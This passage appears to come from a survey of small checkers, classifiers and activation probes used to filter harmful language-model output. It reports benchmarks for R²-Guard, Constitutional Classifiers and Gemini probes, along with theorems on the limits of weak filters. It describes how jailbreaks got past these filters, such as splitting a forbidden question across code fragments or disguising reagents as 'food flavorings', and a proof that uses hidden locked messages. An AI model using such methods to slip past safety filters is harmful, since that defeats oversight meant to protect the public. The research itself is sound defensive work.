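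The theorem doesn't cover stickers. Its proof needs a distance measure in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and patch size doesn't meet that requirement. A patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right can each be small, but no small patch covers both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a checker that reliably detects stickers on a stop sign would imply a breakthrough in classification.

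## Do small models work as checkers for language models?

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply anyway. Several AI companies now add small checkers that block harmful text. These stop most known jailbreaks and need little computation. But nobody can certify them against every attack, and a theorem shows that for some language models, no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

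### Categories of harm joined by rules

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applied the logic of the road-sign systems to text. Its filter has separate detectors for categories of harm, such as self-harm and sexual content, and one for whether a text is unsafe at all. The detectors come from three existing filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5. A reasoning component then corrects the probability that the text is unsafe by adding up possible worlds, as COLEP does.

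Some rules, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", link a category to the final answer, which makes the self-harm detector a permissive checker. Other rules, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm", link two categories.

In an invented example, the detector for self-harm instructions outputs 0.9 on some text, while the self-harm detector and the general detector for unsafe text each output 0.3. A rule that self-harm content is unsafe, with a weight of 3, raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.30 to 0.37. Adding a rule of the same weight that self-harm instructions are self-harm content raises it to 0.60, because the 0.9 score can now affect the result through the self-harm category.

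Kang and Li compared filters on six collections of safe and unsafe text. They measured AUPRC, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and the share of unsafe texts that are flagged, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. The other columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that each filter caught, first unaltered and then under three jailbreak methods.

| Filter | AUPRC | Unaltered | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
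|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 | 54.1 | 66.3 | 31.4 | 5.6 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 49.1 | 10.1 |
| Highest score from all the detectors, no rules | 0.816 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 55.7 | 27.8 |
| R²-Guard | 0.869 | 100 | 94.8 | 58.1 | 37.5 |

The third row is the best comparison because it uses the same detectors without the rules. About half of R²-Guard's AUPRC lead over the single filters comes from having more detectors, and the other half comes from the reasoning component. A trained combination without rules might have closed some of the remaining gap, but Kang and Li don't report testing one.

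The attack results are harder to interpret because all the prompts were harmful and a filter succeeded if its score passed 0.5. A filter that flagged everything would have got 100%, and R²-Guard may simply produce higher scores. One of its two methods for setting rule weights trains on simulated prompts with random category scores and labels a prompt unsafe if any score is above 0.5. With ten independent categories, that would make 1,023 out of 1,024 simulated prompts unsafe, so this training does little to keep the scores of safe prompts low. AUPRC is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

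The closest thing to an adaptive attack used a distilled copy of the filter, as in the KEMLP tests, and R²-Guard still caught 97.3% of those prompts. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to reword a request repeatedly, got past the filter much more often. Rewording may have made some of the missed prompts harmless, as in Kang and Li's example, where "grab the gun" becomes "grab the water gun".

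### Classifiers trained from written rules

Most checkers for language models have no logical rules. A small language model reads the prompt, the reply or both, and outputs a score for harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trains such classifiers:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals isn't.
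2. A language model without safety training generates prompts and replies for every item on the list.
3. Other language models translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks.
4. The developers train one classifier on the prompts and another on the replies. The second updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop a reply halfway.

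The first version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the checkers weren't weak. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Over more than 3,000 hours, 183 active testers tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. No submitted jailbreak worked on all ten, but a system that refuses this much ordinary traffic should be hard to jailbreak.

The second version used classifiers based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the main model alone and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. The refusal figure is uncertain because it represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

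Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. According to the company's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole subject. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was good enough.

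Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the smaller ones caught fewer jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

### Reading the main model's activations

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways to get past the earlier system. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of code and tell the main model to reassemble it. The attacker can also have the main model disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier that reads only the reply may find nothing wrong.

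Their first fix was to have one classifier read the reply together with the prompt. This made the system more robust but increased the computation needed for checking by half. To save computation, they next had a small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier then uses some extra computation but doesn't lead to a refusal.

The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations (the numbers in its inner layers). The main model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

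In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost of checking (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
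| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refuses one query in 2,000. It adds about 1% to the main model's computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, another company summary. The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in computation. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious jailbreaks on average, but testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

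The counts also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the paid test found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the test found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

A probe shares its whole backbone with the main model, which was a serious weakness in the image experiments. Sharing may matter less here because a jailbreak usually doesn't make the main model misread the request. To give a useful answer about a dangerous chemical, the model has to represent that chemical, and the probe can detect that representation even when the jailbreak works. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

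### Results from other companies in 2026

Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe passed 8% of cases to a language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars are wide. In a separate comparison, such a combination did better than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

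Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a harmful sentence hardly changes the average score of a long document. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. But they write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

The newest figures come from Reflection AI, where Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with 350,000 parameters for a main model with 501 billion, as reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read only the text. Both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult conversations. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same procedure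 as the test labels.

Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on the main model, and the probe cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker can't react to the probe in a replay.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 uses a similar arrangement, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. If a classifier that reads the model's activations detects a likely problem, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it.

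### What does not carry over from images

Some lessons from images still apply to language models. Checkers help more when they make different mistakes, and a lightweight first check can save most of the computation. But attacks on language models have no agreed perturbation budget. Image attacks are limited to small changes because those shouldn't alter the correct label. A reply that explains how to make a weapon is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so, as Rando and colleagues point out, the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to and can write anything.

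Without a perturbation budget, there is no radius to certify. Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification doesn't apply either, because it requires a distance between inputs. Harm also has no formal definition, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. If the judge resembles the filter, it may miss the same attacks. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so a failed automated search is weak evidence that a filter is robust.

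Researchers have tried alternatives to a budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how many computing operations an attacker needs, but it tested only three families of attack, none designed to beat a particular defence. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checks mathematically whether a filter flags every point in a region of its internal representation where similar harmful prompts cluster. Such a proof does not cover harmful prompts whose wording puts them outside the region.

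Disguising a request also makes the main model less capable, which limits how useful the disguise is to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% with one kind of disguise and 32.3% with another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a bad answer. The difference between the two disguises suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

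Strict rules between tasks are also scarce. Every stop sign has eight sides, but no feature of the text is present in every harmful request, so a preventive checker has little to look for. R²-Guard's example rule, that instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm, is true by definition. It resembles the rule that a rose is a flower, which did little to stop attacks on CIFAR-100. Hiding an octagon and altering the number on a sign require different changes to the image, but a prompt that avoids being flagged as instructions for self-harm may well avoid being flagged as self-harm too.

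A small filter may also fail on harms that it wasn't trained for. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It wrongly blocked 9% and 10% of the harmless cases, respectively. False alarm rates also vary with the filter and the test. On one set of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), they were 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service.

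### A theorem about weak filters

The main model can sometimes decode a message that a weaker filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can defeat a filter completely. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the main model does. Its designers may query the main model while training the filter, but the filter can't use the model's weights or inner workings afterwards.

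According to the theorem, for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. Writing the harmful prompts takes about as long as writing the harmless ones.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, whose security rests on unproven assumptions.
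- The filter has much less running time than the main model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a filter as powerful as the main model could replace it and would raise the same questions about whether to trust it.
- The filter has to let harmless prompts through nearly always, and there have to be many different ones. Otherwise it could block everything, or everything except a short list.

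The theorem shows only that some such models exist. The model in the proof looks for locked messages and obeys them. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. The scattered-code attack on Anthropic's first classifiers is a mild real example of the same problem, because the main model could assemble a question that the prompt filter missed.

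Two further theorems cover filters with more computing power than the main model, but in both the model uses a cryptographic key to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem shows that, for some definitions of harm, a filter that reads replies can't distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones, even if it runs longer than the main model. This limit doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise in the text.

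Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that no design for a weak external filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that external filters can't make AI systems safe. A filter could stop most attacks on a particular model, or all of them if the filter has as much computing power as the model and the model doesn't cooperate with the attacker. The theorems also don't rule out probes. By the time a probe reads the main model's activations, the model may already have done the slow work of decoding the message. But nobody has proved that a small probe could detect the decoded message.

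### Combining weak checkers when nobody is attacking

Weak checkers can also pick the right answer from many attempts at the same question. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and a system called Weaver then used 33 other models to score the answers. The table shows average results on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

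| How the system chose an answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten top-ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Even a perfect checker can't reach 100% accuracy, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was right. Weaver came within about four points of a perfect checker's score, while the plain average of ten checkers barely improved on taking the first answer. Weaver did better mainly because it gave the better checkers more weight and dropped the worst.

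Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree, with almost no labelled data. For example, suppose three checkers make independent mistakes, and each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, provided each is right more than half the time.

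This calculation relies on the same kind of independence assumption as KEMLP's theorems. Two checkers that share mistakes agree more often, so Weaver would overrate them. Checkers share some mistakes even without an attacker. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gain from each extra checker shrank because the checkers tended to be wrong about the same hard questions. An attacker could make this problem much worse by searching for a wrong answer that many of the checkers accept.
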